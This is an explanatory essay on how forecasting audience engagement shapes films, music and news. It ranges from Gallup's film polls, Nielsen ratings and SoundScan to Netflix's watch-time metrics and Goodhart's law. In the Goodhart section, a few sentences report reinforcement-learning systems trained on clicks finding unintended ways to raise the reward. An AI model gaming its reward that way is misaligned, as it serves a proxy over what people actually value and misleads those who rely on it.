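# How optimizing films, music, news and advertising for predicted engagement changes what gets made

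## What is optimized and what audiences value

Film studios, streaming services, record labels, news publishers and advertisers try to forecast how an audience will respond to a work before they commit money to it. They increasingly base these forecasts on records of behaviour, such as which headline people clicked, how long they watched and whether they finished. This behaviour is a rough guide to what people value, and sometimes a poor one.

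On July 30, 2025, Amazon's Prime Video released *War of the Worlds*, an 89-minute version of H. G. Wells's novel in which Ice Cube plays a government surveillance analyst who follows an alien invasion largely from his computer. Within days it was fifth among all films and series on US streaming services, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Claims 7 of This Week’s Streaming Top 10 Slots*, which used viewing data from a panel of more than 3 million households. It also topped Prime Video's own most-watched chart, as SlashFilm's *Ice Cube's Bizarre Remake Of A Sci-Fi Classic* reported. But its scores on Rotten Tomatoes' *War of the Worlds* page are only 4% from 51 critics and 20% from more than 2,500 viewers. Timur Bekmambetov, one of the producers, later said he would rather have three weeks at number one on Amazon than a good review.

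The film shows that a widely disliked work can still be heavily watched, but a forecasting model should not be blamed for it. Universal approved it in autumn 2020, under lockdown, and meant it for cinemas. It was shot in fifteen days on a budget below $10 million. The pandemic and the budget are enough to explain why so much of it happens on a screen.

Engagement is observed audience behaviour, such as clicks, plays, viewing time, completions, shares and comments. Predicted engagement is a company's forecast of that behaviour, made before it commissions, releases or shows a work. Audience value is what people judge, on reflection, to be worth their time or money. Because audience value is much harder to observe, companies use a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Viewing hours are a proxy for audience value in roughly the way that exam results are a proxy for learning.

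Critics' scores don't measure what audiences value either. *All's Fair*, a legal drama starring Kim Kardashian, opened on Hulu in November 2025 with a critics' score of 0%. It drew 3.2 million views in three days, the service's biggest scripted debut in three years according to TheWrap's *‘All’s Fair’ Laughs Off the Hate With 3.2 Million Views*. Soon afterwards the entertainment site Bleeding Cool reported scores of 5% from critics and 67% from viewers. Critics and viewers disagreed about the show, and engagement may have tracked viewers' opinions quite well. *War of the Worlds* is the better example of a gap between engagement and audience value because most of the viewers who rated it disliked it too.

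Netflix has publicly changed its mind about how good a proxy viewing time is. Early in 2024 it told shareholders that engagement, meaning time spent, was its "best proxy for customer satisfaction" (quoted in TheWrap's *Netflix to Stop Reporting Subscriber Numbers in 2025*). Its *What We Watched the First Half of 2025* (2025) still described watch time as "our best indicator of member happiness". By January 2026, in its *FINAL Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Netflix was calling engagement "one proxy" for the health of the business. Six months later, in its *FINAL Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), it conceded that it had used engagement as a shorthand for value and that "not all hours are equal". It now wanted to count quality (how much members enjoy and love a title) and variety as well as quantity.

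Investors had some reason to be suspicious of the timing. Viewing hours grew only 1.5% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026, and in the same letter Netflix cut its detailed viewing reports from two a year to one. It also published no figure for enjoyment. But Netflix had already warned in *What We Watched*, its report on viewing in the first half of 2023, that hours alone do not determine success. Its figures on live events also suggest that viewing hours are an incomplete measure. Netflix expected live programming to account for just over 5% of its content spending in 2026 and about 1% of viewing hours, yet six of its ten biggest sign-up days in the past five years came from live events.

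Even the unit used to count viewing is a choice. Netflix defines a "view" as hours viewed divided by running time, which makes long series and short films comparable. By this measure, two people who each stop halfway through a film together count as one view.

Predicted engagement can influence whether a company funds a film or series, a decision known as greenlighting. It can also shape production choices, such as the length, the cast and the pace of the opening minutes, and determine how the company packages and promotes the finished work, from the headline or thumbnail to its place on the home screen.

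Packaging is well suited to A/B tests, experiments in which a company shows different versions to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. The usual measure is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times the item appeared. On a large service, most promotion is handled by a recommender system, software that chooses or ranks items for each user, usually by predicted engagement. Testing thumbnails doesn't change the film they promote, but it can affect what gets filmed later if directors learn which images perform best and start to shoot scenes that will supply them.

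### Four ways to measure audience value

Payment is the most obviously appealing measure of what audiences value, because it costs them money. But a streaming subscription buys access to thousands of titles at once, so the monthly fee is almost no guide to how much a subscriber values any one of them. Sign-up dates are slightly more informative, since someone who joins on the day of a big fight has probably paid to watch it.

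Ratings after viewing apply to a particular work and come from people who have presumably seen it, but a single number can reflect very different reactions. A viewer on Rotten Tomatoes found *War of the Worlds* "so astonishingly bad" that it counted among the best films they had ever seen, and the site's digest of audience reviews includes the phrase "guilty pleasure". Those viewers got something out of watching, but whether they give a high or low score depends on what each of them thinks a score is for.

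Researchers can also ask people in advance for a considered choice, such as what they would like to watch next week. Asking early removes the influence of autoplaying trailers and tiredness at the end of the day. But people can name an ambitious documentary without having to watch it, so they may describe the viewer they would like to be. Clicks and stated wishes do differ, but the difference alone doesn't show which is closer to what people value.

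Another measure is lasting attachment, which includes rewatching, recommending a work to friends and buying the soundtrack. On the weekly viewing chart that had *War of the Worlds* in fifth place, the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters* was just one place higher. *KPop Demon Hunters* went on to become the first title to spend more than 52 consecutive weeks in Netflix's Global Top 10, and it also led to a sing-along release in cinemas, hit music and fast-selling merchandise. But attachment takes time to measure, and an executive who must decide this month cannot wait a year. The executive therefore forecasts it from early engagement, the proxy that attachment was supposed to correct.

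### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers try to use it to guide policy (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). Most people now know it as the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

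David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the saying. *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes each with a small model. The two that matter most for films, music and news are gaming and selection on a noisy proxy.

Choosing the project that scores highest on a proxy means choosing partly for luck, even if nobody behaves badly. If the proxy is U = V + X, where V is a project's true value and X is noise unrelated to value, then a project with a very high U probably has both a high V and a high X.

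Suppose a studio has 100 projects and makes the one with the highest forecast. The forecasts correlate 0.5 with the projects' value, and both are normally distributed. The highest of 100 forecasts is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen project's expected value is 0.5 × 2.5, or about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. If value has a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast is value plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.5 means the forecast has a standard deviation of 2. The highest forecast is then about 5 points above average, of which, on average, about 1.25 are value and 3.75 are noise.

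The studio can still expect to do better than if it had picked a project at random, which would have an expected value of zero on this scale. A perfect forecast would have yielded 2.5, so the noisy forecast captures half of the possible gain. The winner has roughly a one in twelve chance of being worse than the average project. Widening the search to 1,000 projects raises the winner's proxy score to about 3.2 and its expected value to about 1.6, so the gap between the two also grows.

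Some readers object to calling this Goodhart's law because, as *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* points out, the statistical relation between proxy and goal still holds among the top scorers. That seems right, though limited. *Embedded Agency* treats this form as the easiest to correct, using Bayes' rule, which in the example means halving every forecast. If all the forecasts are equally noisy, this changes the studio's expectations but not its choice. If some are noisier than others, the correction can change the choice too. Suppose the studio can forecast sequels more accurately than original stories. It should then discount the originals more heavily, so it may choose a sequel over an original that had a higher raw score. Correcting the forecasts properly could therefore narrow the range of films the studio makes.

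The example is also mild because it assumes a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that when the gap between proxy and goal follows a normal curve, the law holds only in a very weak form. When the gap instead follows a power law with thicker tails than the goal's, enormous errors are less rare, and the correlation between proxy and goal turns negative among the top scorers. Selecting more strictly on the proxy then gives worse results on the goal. A video that draws a huge audience for reasons unrelated to its merits would be an error of this kind, though whether errors in real forecasts follow such a distribution is an empirical question.

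Gaming works differently, because makers change their work in response to the measure. Suppose a documentary maker has ten weeks to spend. Each week of reporting and editing adds 2 points to the film's value and 2 points to its predicted engagement. Weeks spent on hooks (the teaser, the cliffhangers, the thumbnail) add nothing to value, but the first adds 5 points to predicted engagement, the second 4, the third 3 and the fourth 1, as the tricks run out.

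If she spends all ten weeks on substance, the film scores 20 on both value and the proxy. If the commissioner pays by the proxy, each of the first three weeks spent on hooks earns more than the 2 points a week of substance would, but a fourth does not. She therefore spends three weeks on hooks and seven on substance. The commissioner sees the proxy rise 30%, to 26, but the film's value falls 30%, to 14. A rival who spends all ten weeks on substance makes a film with a value of 20 but loses the commission.

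Cutting every forecast in half would not help here, since the gamed film would still rank first. The example favours this result by giving hooks no value, though a good teaser helps people find a film they will enjoy. The result comes from combining a fixed budget with a proxy that rewards something other than value. In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a related problem, in which proxies cover only some of the features people care about. They showed that optimizing such a proxy can, under certain assumptions, lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes, a result discussed in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) attributes part of the failure of metrics to the online environment and current business practices. Researchers have also modelled the contest between creators and platforms as a formal game.

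Gaming also doesn't require a person who intends it. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward to increase the reward. If the reward is clicks, training favours whatever produces clicks, including methods no designer had in mind. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same pattern across a wide range of test environments.

### Narrowing and preference shift

Critics of engagement-driven culture often conflate the complaint that it narrows what gets made with the complaint that it changes what people like. Narrowing is a loss of variety, which is how much the available or consumed works differ from one another. Researchers measure variety in several ways, which can give different results. A preference shift is a change in what a person likes, not in what companies offer them.

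A catalogue and its audience's preferences can change independently. If a streaming service stops funding westerns, its catalogue narrows, but the people who loved westerns may still want them. If a recommender system steers someone towards cooking contests until they acquire a taste for them, their preferences change even though the catalogue is as varied as before. Viewing data can look much the same in both cases, with fewer hours of westerns watched. Telling the two apart would require offering viewers westerns again and seeing who watches them.

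There are also rival explanations for both claims. Variety can fall because films become so expensive that a studio can afford few failures and returns to what has worked before. It can also fall when a few buyers with similar needs decide what gets funded. Audiences may want familiar things, or their tastes may have changed for reasons unrelated to forecasts of engagement.

Viewing figures lend some support to the demand explanation. Entertainment Strategy Guy (2025), in *IP Has Taken Over Streaming*, found that only 14 of the hundreds of films ever released on streaming had passed 30 million viewing hours in an opening week. Original films used to fill that group, but sequels and films from existing franchises now dominate it, and Netflix's top five includes *Happy Gilmore 2* and *Beverly Hills Cop: Axel F*. Viewers clearly watch sequels. But they choose among films that studios have already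 funded and advertised, and a franchise film that comes to streaming from cinemas also benefits from its earlier marketing campaign. The count therefore cannot separate audience demand from the effect of what companies offered and promoted.

The same rival causes complicate claims of preference shift, because they can change what people watch without changing what they like. A price rise can send a viewer to a cheaper service with different programmes, and a merger can remove a favourite genre from the service they already have. Viewing also changes with circumstances, so a parent who now watches mostly cartoons may still like thrillers. Where taste has changed, the cause may be age, friends or fashion. Showing that optimization caused the change requires a comparison with similar people whom the optimized system did not reach, or reached less.

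## Ratings, test audiences and the first theory of sameness, 1930s to 1991

Hollywood was predicting what audiences would do decades before it had any viewing data. A producer in the 1930s could read fan mail and the trade press or, like Adolph Zukor of Paramount, turn round in his cinema seat to watch the audience. George Gallup, better known for his election polls, was more systematic. According to the historian Susan Ohmer, who wrote a book on Gallup, his polling was the film industry's first full-scale attempt at empirical market research.

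*On the March* (Kann, 1944), published in the trade paper Motion Picture Herald, reported that Gallup founded the business in 1937 to see whether the methods he used on public issues would work on entertainment. The studio RKO signed an exclusive contract. Time magazine reported that RKO's president, George Schaefer, had seen some of Gallup's unpublished polls and commissioned a large study of cinema-goers. Later clients of Gallup's Audience Research Institute included the producers David O. Selznick, Hal Wallis and J. Arthur Rank.

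Interviewers asked a cross-section of the public to make simple choices. One question in Gallup's papers was whether people would go to see a film with Title A or Title B (Radio Iowa, 2012). According to Kann, the crucial stage was the "Want-to-See" test, which measured whether people wanted to see a film badly enough to pay for it. This was an early form of predicted engagement, and the institute could measure it before the studio had shot anything.

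According to *Cinema*, a Time article on the institute, a film's Want-to-See score depended on its theme, title, cast and, least of all, its "treatment", meaning the script, direction and acting. If the first three scored below average, the studio could scrap the project or, as Time noted, quickly sell the story to a company that wasn't a client. By the time of the article, the institute had tested 5,000 story ideas, of which 900 had become films. These figures don't show how many stories studios dropped because of the tests, since studios always considered far more stories than they filmed.

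The low rank of treatment suited the method, because someone interviewed on a doorstep can react to a star or a title but not to a scene that nobody has directed yet. A producer who wanted a high score therefore had reason to spend money on what an interviewer could describe in a question, like the documentary maker who spends her weeks on hooks.

For finished films, the institute had a better instrument, a torch-like device with a dial that preview audiences turned to the right when they liked what was on the screen. Studios also had to decide which preview audiences to trust. In 1942 RKO showed Orson Welles's *The Magnificent Ambersons* in Pomona and Pasadena, two cities near Los Angeles, and used hostile comments from Pomona to justify recutting the film against Welles's wishes. The studio may have thought Pomona's younger, more working-class audience was closer to the general public.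 In Columbia University Press's *An Interview with Susan Ohmer*, Ohmer said that preview questionnaires still use many of Gallup's categories.

### How ratings set the price of airtime

Radio listeners paid nothing for programmes, so a station's income came from advertisers, who wanted to know how many people they were reaching. In 1930 the researcher Archibald Crossley began telephoning households to ask what they had listened to the day before. A. C. Nielsen's company later avoided relying on listeners' memory by attaching a device called the Audimeter to radio sets in a sample of homes, which recorded when each set was on and where it was tuned. Nielsen began a national radio service in 1942 and extended its ratings to television in 1950.

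A rating is the percentage of homes with a set that are tuned to a given programme. Advertisers use it to calculate the cost per thousand homes. Suppose 40 million homes have a television and the going price for a one-minute commercial is $3 per thousand homes. A programme with a rating of 20 reaches 8 million homes, so the network can charge $24,000 for the minute. If the rating falls to 19, the network earns $1,200 less from each commercial.

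This arrangement worked because buyers and sellers accepted the same number, even though it was crude. The Audimeter tracked the set rather than the viewer, so a television playing to an empty room counted in full. When Nielsen later introduced "people meters", on which members of a household logged their own viewing, the results differed enough from what the industry believed to cause an uproar. No version of the rating distinguished programmes people loved from those they had merely left on.

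### Steiner's model of programme choice

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner asked what stations would broadcast if each tried only to attract the largest audience. In his model, every listener wants one type of programme and switches off if it isn't available. Stations that offer the same type split its audience equally, and advertisers pay the same amount for every listener.

If 780 of 1,000 television viewers want only comedy and the other 220 want only opera, the first channel shows comedy. A second channel would get 220 viewers with opera but 390 with comedy, so it shows comedy too. A third also shows comedy, because splitting the comedy audience three ways still gives it 260 viewers. The fourth shows opera, because a quarter of the comedy audience is only 195 people.

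| Competing channels | Showing comedy | Showing opera | Viewers per comedy channel | Viewers served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 780 | 780 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 390 | 780 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 260 | 780 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 260 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 111 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 111 | 1,000 |

A monopolist with two channels would show comedy on one and opera on the other. A second comedy channel would only take viewers from the first, leaving the total at 780, while opera would add 220. The monopolist therefore serves everybody with two channels, while the three competitors leave opera lovers with nothing to watch.

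The third competitor gains 260 viewers by showing comedy, but it takes all of them from its rivals, so the total audience doesn't grow. The monopolist owns both channels, so it can't gain viewers this way.

The narrowing in this example comes from competition for a shared audience. The channels all know exactly how many people want opera, and nobody's taste changes, so more accurate ratings would not help. Adding channels would, but slowly, because a second opera channel appears only when there are nine channels in total.

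### Second choices and strong preferences

Steiner's case for monopoly depends heavily on the assumption that viewers refuse everything but their favourite. In 1977 Jack Beebe allowed for second choices, and also for programme costs, different patterns of taste and an unlimited number of channels. He concluded that the best market structure depends on viewers' preferences and the number of channels.

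Suppose all 1,000 viewers would watch a quiz show if their favourite were not on. The monopolist would now run a single quiz channel, because it would reach everybody and a second channel would add cost but no viewers. Nobody would get their first choice. Three competitors would still all show comedy, which is bad for opera lovers but gives 780 people what they most want. With five competitors, four would show comedy and one opera, because a quiz channel would lose its audience to a rival showing something they preferred. In this example, monopoly leads to bland programming that everyone will accept, and competition with enough channels eliminates it.

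Also in 1977, Michael Spence and Bruce Owen considered how much viewers value programs. Suppose an advertiser pays 10 cents a viewer. An opera broadcast with 220 viewers earns $22, while a third comedy channel with 260 viewers earns $26. If 20 of the opera viewers would pay $30 each for the broadcast and the other 200 would pay $1 each, opera is worth $800 to its audience. If each of the 780 comedy fans would pay 50 cents, comedy is worth $390 to all of them together. A channel that maximizes advertising revenue would still choose the third comedy, because it earns $4 more.

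Charging viewers directly partly corrects this. At a price of $30, the opera channel earns $600 from its keenest viewers, so it will broadcast an opera that costs $500. That price shuts out 200 people who would have paid a dollar, although letting them watch would cost nothing. If the opera costs $700, the channel won't show it, because no single price raises that much, even though the broadcast is worth $800 to its audience. Expensive programmes for small, devoted audiences are at a disadvantage under either system, but much less so when viewers pay. Subscription streaming, which sells a whole catalogue for one fee, doesn't fit neatly into either case.

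### Radio mergers as a test

Steiner's prediction that a common owner will give its stations different programming is hard to test, because ownership and programming both respond to local demand. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 created something close to an experiment. It raised the number of radio stations one company could own in a local US market from three or four to five in the smallest markets and eight in the largest, and mergers followed quickly. Berry and Waldfogel (2001), in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?*, compared 243 US markets in 1993 and 1997. They measured variety by the number of programming formats on the air, such as country, top 40 and classical.

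They didn't expect theory to settle the matter. In one of their examples, two rival stations both sit at the centre of a line of tastes, and after merging they move apart, each to a point a quarter of the way in from one end. In another, the merged owner closes a station. In a third, the owner keeps its stations apart but close enough together to leave no gap for a newcomer.

The average number of owners per market fell from 18.6 to 14.9, and it fell most where the new law allowed the most consolidation.

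| Stations received in 1993 | Change in owners | Change in stations | Change in formats | Change in formats per station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | −0.33 | +3.94 | +2.73 | +0.004 |
| 15 to 29 | −3.56 | +3.44 | +3.39 | +0.065 |
| 30 or more | −8.95 | +1.15 | +4.18 | +0.104 |

The markets that lost the most owners gained the fewest stations and the most formats. To reduce the risk that local demand was driving both changes, Berry and Waldfogel used only the part of the fall in the number of owners that could be predicted from the legal size bands. On that estimate, a market that lost ten owners gained about three fewer stations and one and a half more formats than it otherwise would have.

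The increase in formats per station remains when Berry and Waldfogel use 1989 data from 158 of the markets to remove trends that were already under way, but the estimated increase in total formats is then close to zero. Even so, none of the estimates based on the legal change shows a significant loss of variety, which counts against the assumption that mergers make radio more uniform.

Counting formats is also only a rough way to measure variety, because some formats overlap more than others. Fourteen of the top 30 songs on rock stations were also in the top 30 on alternative stations, while country and jazz shared none of theirs with any other format. Berry and Waldfogel used these overlaps to find that 28% of pairs of stations with the same owner in the same city had similar but not identical formats, compared with 18% of all pairs. The figure was 22% for pairs with the same owner in different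 cities, so a company's expertise in certain kinds of music explains only part of the difference. The rest seems to come from owners filling gaps in the market before a competitor could.

Sweeting (2010), in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, looked more closely at music stations and found that mergers did not increase variety across the market. When a company bought a competing station, it made the two stations less alike, and their combined audience grew. But the stations became more like other companies' stations, and the new listeners came from rivals in the same format.

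Steiner was therefore right about how an owner treats its own stations, but his conclusion doesn't apply to the whole market. His monopolist controlled every channel, while a merged radio company still has competitors, and a station it moves out of one crowded format can crowd another.

His complaint about wasteful duplication has held up better, at least by a narrow measure. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, in *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets*, estimated that a planner who considered only the interests of stations and advertisers would close 50% to 60% of the stations in most formats. The estimate leaves out listeners' enjoyment, so it doesn't show how many stations would be too many for them.

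### Billboard changes how it counts

In the Steiner model everyone knows the size of each audience. The record industry did not, and in 1991 it learned how inaccurate its picture had been. The trade magazine Billboard had long built its charts from reports by shops, wholesalers and radio stations. In the mid-1970s a shop received a list of about 200 singles, ranked its 15 best sellers and marked the records on the list "very good", "good" or "fair". The ranking did not show whether a record led by one copy or by 100,000. McCourt and Rothenbuhler (1997), in *SoundScan and the consolidation of control in the popular music industry*, add that staff in rock shops often left country and rhythm and blues off their pop reports, and that record labels gave shop employees favours in return for reporting sales that had not happened.

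SoundScan, a new company, collected sales data from barcode scanners at shop tills. Billboard adopted its figures for the main album chart in May 1991 and for the Hot 100 singles chart that November. N.W.A's rap album *Efil4zaggin* entered the new album chart at number 2. In the same week it entered the rhythm and blues chart, which Billboard still compiled the old way, at number 50. That September Garth Brooks became the first country singer to enter the album chart at number 1.

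College-oriented albums lost ground, dropping from 18 of the top 200 to 11 in a single week. Thirty-four older albums returned to the chart in SoundScan's first week, compared with no more than four in any week of the previous three years. Listeners' tastes can't have changed that much in seven days. The Ringer (2021) wrote that SoundScan helped people see that the genre revolutions "had already happened".

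McCourt and Rothenbuhler then followed the charts to the end of 1994. An average of 7.4 new songs entered the Hot 100 each week before the switch, and 6.6 did afterwards. New entries to the country album chart fell from about 88 a year to 74. The country albums that did enter started higher. In the three and a half years after the switch, 50 reached the top 15 in their first week, up from seven in the three and a third years before it.

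McCourt and Rothenbuhler read the slower turnover as a sign that large companies were tightening their control. It could equally mean that the old charts had exaggerated turnover. Labels had used false reports partly to make new acts look more successful than they were, so accurate counting removed an advantage that unknown musicians had enjoyed.

SoundScan had biases too. Only about 600 of the 10,800 shops it tracked were independents, which tended to stock jazz, blues and alternative rock before the chains did. Small labels also could not afford the data.

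By June 1992 five of the six major record groups were subscribers. A spokesperson for one of them, Bertelsmann, said the figures let it spot "breakout situations" early and spend more intelligently. Concert promoters bought regional sales figures to plan tours. Labels also changed how they released albums. A promoter at Interscope Records said they used to send a record to radio and shops at the same time, but now built awareness first through touring, radio and music television. That helps explain the higher first-week positions, since a chart based on actual sales fully counts a rush of buyers on release.

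N. Anand and Richard Peterson, in *When Market Information Constitutes Fields*, used the Billboard charts to argue that companies understand a market largely through the information that circulates about it. A new way of compiling that information can therefore give "a major jolt" to the whole industry's picture of its business, even if customers behave as before. The 1991 switch fits this account well for promotion and release plans. There is less evidence that it changed which music labels recorded, and much of what McCourt and Rothenbuhler wrote about labels favouring proven acts was a prediction.

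A later change to the same charts gives more direct evidence about the music itself. Billboard ranked country songs by radio play until 2012, when it began to count downloads and other consumption too. Yuan Shi analysed the sound of tens of thousands of recordings and found that artists and labels responded with more songs that mixed country with pop, hip-hop or rock (Magnus-Sharpe, 2023, *Listeners control the dial in genre-crossing music*). Shi argues that listeners were already more open to such songs than country radio stations were. Under the new formula, listeners' choices counted towards a hit, which gave producers a reason to make more of these songs.

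Whether variety increased depends on how it is measured, because a country song that borrows from pop is less like other country songs and more like pop. Better information also need not push companies towards sameness. In *Whatever you want, whatever you like*, Zanella, Cillo and Verona (2022) found that once the US music industry's market data included streaming, it showed growing demand for novelty and variety.

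## Forecasting a film's revenue before it is made, 1983 to 2026

A film studio has to commit most of its money before anyone can buy a ticket. In his 1983 memoir, the screenwriter William Goldman argued that no one in the business could tell what would sell, writing that "Nobody knows anything" (The Ringer, 2016). He also quoted David Picker, a former studio executive, who guessed that he would have done about as well if he had made all the projects he rejected and rejected all the ones he made. No one can test that guess, because films that were never made have no box-office record.

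*Uncertainty in the Movie Industry* (De Vany and Walls, 1999) tested Goldman's claim on 2,015 films released in the United States and Canada from 1984 to 1996. The films took an average of $17.0 million each in cinemas, in 1982–84 dollars, but the median was only $6.9 million.

Suppose a studio releases ten films that take $1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 15, 25 and 96 million. The average is $17 million and the median is $7 million, close to the real figures. Eight of the ten films earn less than the average, so an executive who expects each film to earn that much will usually be disappointed. Without the biggest hit, the average would fall to about $8 million, but the median only to $6 million.

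For the biggest films, those that took at least $40 million, De Vany and Walls fitted a Pareto distribution, a formula that economists also use for large fortunes. It gives the chance that such a film takes more than some amount x:

P(revenue > x) = (k / x)^α, for x ≥ k

Here k is the $40 million threshold, and the exponent α sets how quickly bigger hits become rarer. De Vany and Walls estimated α at 1.91, so a film that has passed $40 million has a 27% chance of passing $80 million, and one that has passed $80 million has the same chance of passing $160 million. If revenues followed a bell curve, each doubling would be much less likely than the one before.

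An exponent below 2 makes the variance infinite. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it depends on the sum of the squared revenues. When revenue doubles, its square quadruples, but the number of films that reach that level falls only by a factor of 3.76 (2 to the power 1.91). Films between $80 million and $160 million therefore add about 6% more to the sum than films between $40 million and $80 million. Each later band adds about 6% more than the one before, so the sum grows without limit. The mean stays finite because revenue only doubles from one band to the next while the number of films falls by a factor of 3.76, so each band adds about half as much to the mean as the last.

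Revenue across any real set of films has a finite variance, since the number of ticket buyers is limited. In practice, the result means that the measured variance can jump whenever a new record hit arrives, so past variance is a poor guide to risk. The estimated exponent is also close to the boundary of 2. De Vany and Walls found that about 8% of films, or roughly 160 in their sample, took more than $40 million. That implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true exponent could easily be above 2. They estimated an exponent of 1.72 for films with a star and 2.26 for films without one.

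They concluded that revenue forecasts have "zero precision", but their own data don't support so strong a claim. The median film with a star took in $32.5 million, compared with $4.9 million for the median film without one. Stars don't account for the whole difference, because their films also get bigger budgets, wider releases and possibly better scripts, but a forecaster can use the pattern without knowing its cause. Profit was much harder to predict. Stars, sequels, genre, age rating and year of release together explained only 12% of the variation in profit, and the median film lost money in cinemas with or without a star.

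*Waterworld*, with Kevin Costner and a $175 million budget, opened on more than 2,000 screens and was down to 500 by its tenth week. *Home Alone* had no stars and opened on about half as many screens, but cinemas kept adding screens until the eighth week, and it earned nearly four times as much as *Waterworld*.

### Portfolios of films

The economic historians Sedgwick and Pokorny replied in *Somebody Must Know Something!* that the same few studios would not have dominated world cinema for almost a century if the business were as risky as Goldman described. They looked at each studio's whole portfolio and counted revenue from television, discs and streaming, which by then supplied about 80% of the total. From 1988 to 2009, the major studios earned a combined return of 34.4% on films with an average budget of $43.3 million. By 2009, about 90% of their films were profitable.

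This is good evidence that film-making can be a sound business, but weaker evidence that anyone can pick hits. De Vany and Walls had themselves suggested that studios might do better to choose portfolios of films than to approve them one at a time. Pooling films reduces risk even if the variance is infinite. With an exponent of 1.91, averaging over 25 films, about a year's output for a large studio, narrows the typical spread by a factor of about 4.6, compared with 5 if the variance were finite. A studio can therefore earn a fairly steady return without knowing which film will supply it. The majors' control of distribution may also have raised their profits.

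The political economist James McMahon offers a stronger challenge to Goldman. *Is Hollywood Running Out of Risk?* (Bichler and Nitzan, 2015) summarises his work, which compared the share of revenue earned by the 10% of films with the highest takings with the share earned by the 10% that opened in the most cinemas. Until the late 1980s the first share was two to three times the second. By the early 2000s they were almost equal, so the films with the widest openings had become the ones that earned the most.

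Bichler and Nitzan interpret this as Hollywood having become much better at prediction. But distributors book cinemas after they have seen the film, and opening on thousands of screens, with advertising to match, itself helps a film earn more. The figures suggest that studios have become better at making their chosen films succeed, but they are much weaker evidence on whether anyone could have identified those successes from the scripts.

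### The Music Lab experiment

Another reason to doubt forecasts is that audiences copy one another. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) describes an experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the same small music market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to play, rate and download.

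The researchers randomly assigned participants either to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs, or to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Each world kept its own download counts, all starting at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made other people's choices much harder to ignore.

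In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, so popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so. Each song's success also varied more between worlds. Salganik and his colleagues measured this by averaging the differences in each song's share of downloads across every pair of worlds. A song with 2% of downloads in one world and 6% in another would contribute four percentage points for that pair. Inequality and variation between worlds were both greater in the second experiment.

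Quality still mattered, if a song's share in the independent group is a fair measure of it. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Because listeners were assigned to worlds at random, the worlds' populations were alike, and no one could have predicted which songs would do best in which world, however much they knew about the songs or the listeners. Two audiences can therefore choose differently without having different tastes, which makes it hard to infer a change in preferences from a chart.

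The songs were free and the bands had no publicity. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where critics and advertising also affect what people choose. If that influence starts by chance, it would make the winner harder to predict. But a studio with a large marketing budget can try to start it on purpose, which might explain why the widest releases have become reliable earners.

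### Predicting returns from the story

The major studios traditionally pay three or four readers to judge each script, and the readers often disagree. In *From Storyline to Box Office* (2006; published in Management Science in 2007), Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang tried to provide a statistical second opinion based only on the story, with no information about stars or marketing. Their sample was 281 films released from 2001 to 2004. They could find electronic scripts for only 52 of these, so they used "spoilers", plot summaries of 4 to 20 pages that viewers had written for a website after seeing the films.

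Three judges with training in cinema answered 22 yes-or-no questions about each story, because no software of the time could. The questions included whether the story had a strong nemesis, a sympathetic hero or a surprise ending. Each question's score was the number of judges who answered yes, from 0 to 3.

A program then counted the words in each summary and gave every word an importance score of (1 − d/D) × N, where D is the number of summaries, d is the number that contain the word, and N is how often the word occurs across all summaries. A word found in every summary, like "the", scores zero, and a very rare word scores little because N is small. The researchers kept the 100 highest-scoring words and condensed them into two scales, one for conversation ("say", "tell", "ask") and one for violent scenes ("shoot", "die"). Microsoft Word's grammar checker supplied a few more measures, including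 the number of sentences and the percentage in the passive voice.

The researchers trained the model, a set of regression trees, on 200 films. A regression tree repeatedly divides films into groups with similar returns. One tree first separated action films from the rest, then divided the action films by how logical they were and the others by whether they had a surprise ending. Small changes in the data can produce a very different tree, so they built 1,000 trees, each from a random resample of the training films, and averaged the predictions.

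The remaining 81 films served as the test. A film's return was 55% of its US box office, the studio's usual share, minus the budget, all divided by the budget. The 30 films with the highest predicted returns had cost $1,044.5 million and brought the studios $1,098.2 million, a gain of 5.1%. Sets of 30 films picked at random lost 18.6% on average, and random sets with a typical mix of age ratings lost 24.4%.

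The researchers also checked whether the forecast put each film on the correct side of the median return in the training data, a loss of 27.2%.

| Actual return | Predicted below median | Predicted above median |
|---|---|---|
| Below median | 34 | 6 |
| Above median | 25 | 16 |

The model classified 50 of the 81 films correctly, or 62%. Of the 22 films it predicted would earn above-median returns, 16 did. A studio that followed it strictly would have avoided 34 of the 40 weaker performers, but would also have turned down 25 of the 41 better performers.

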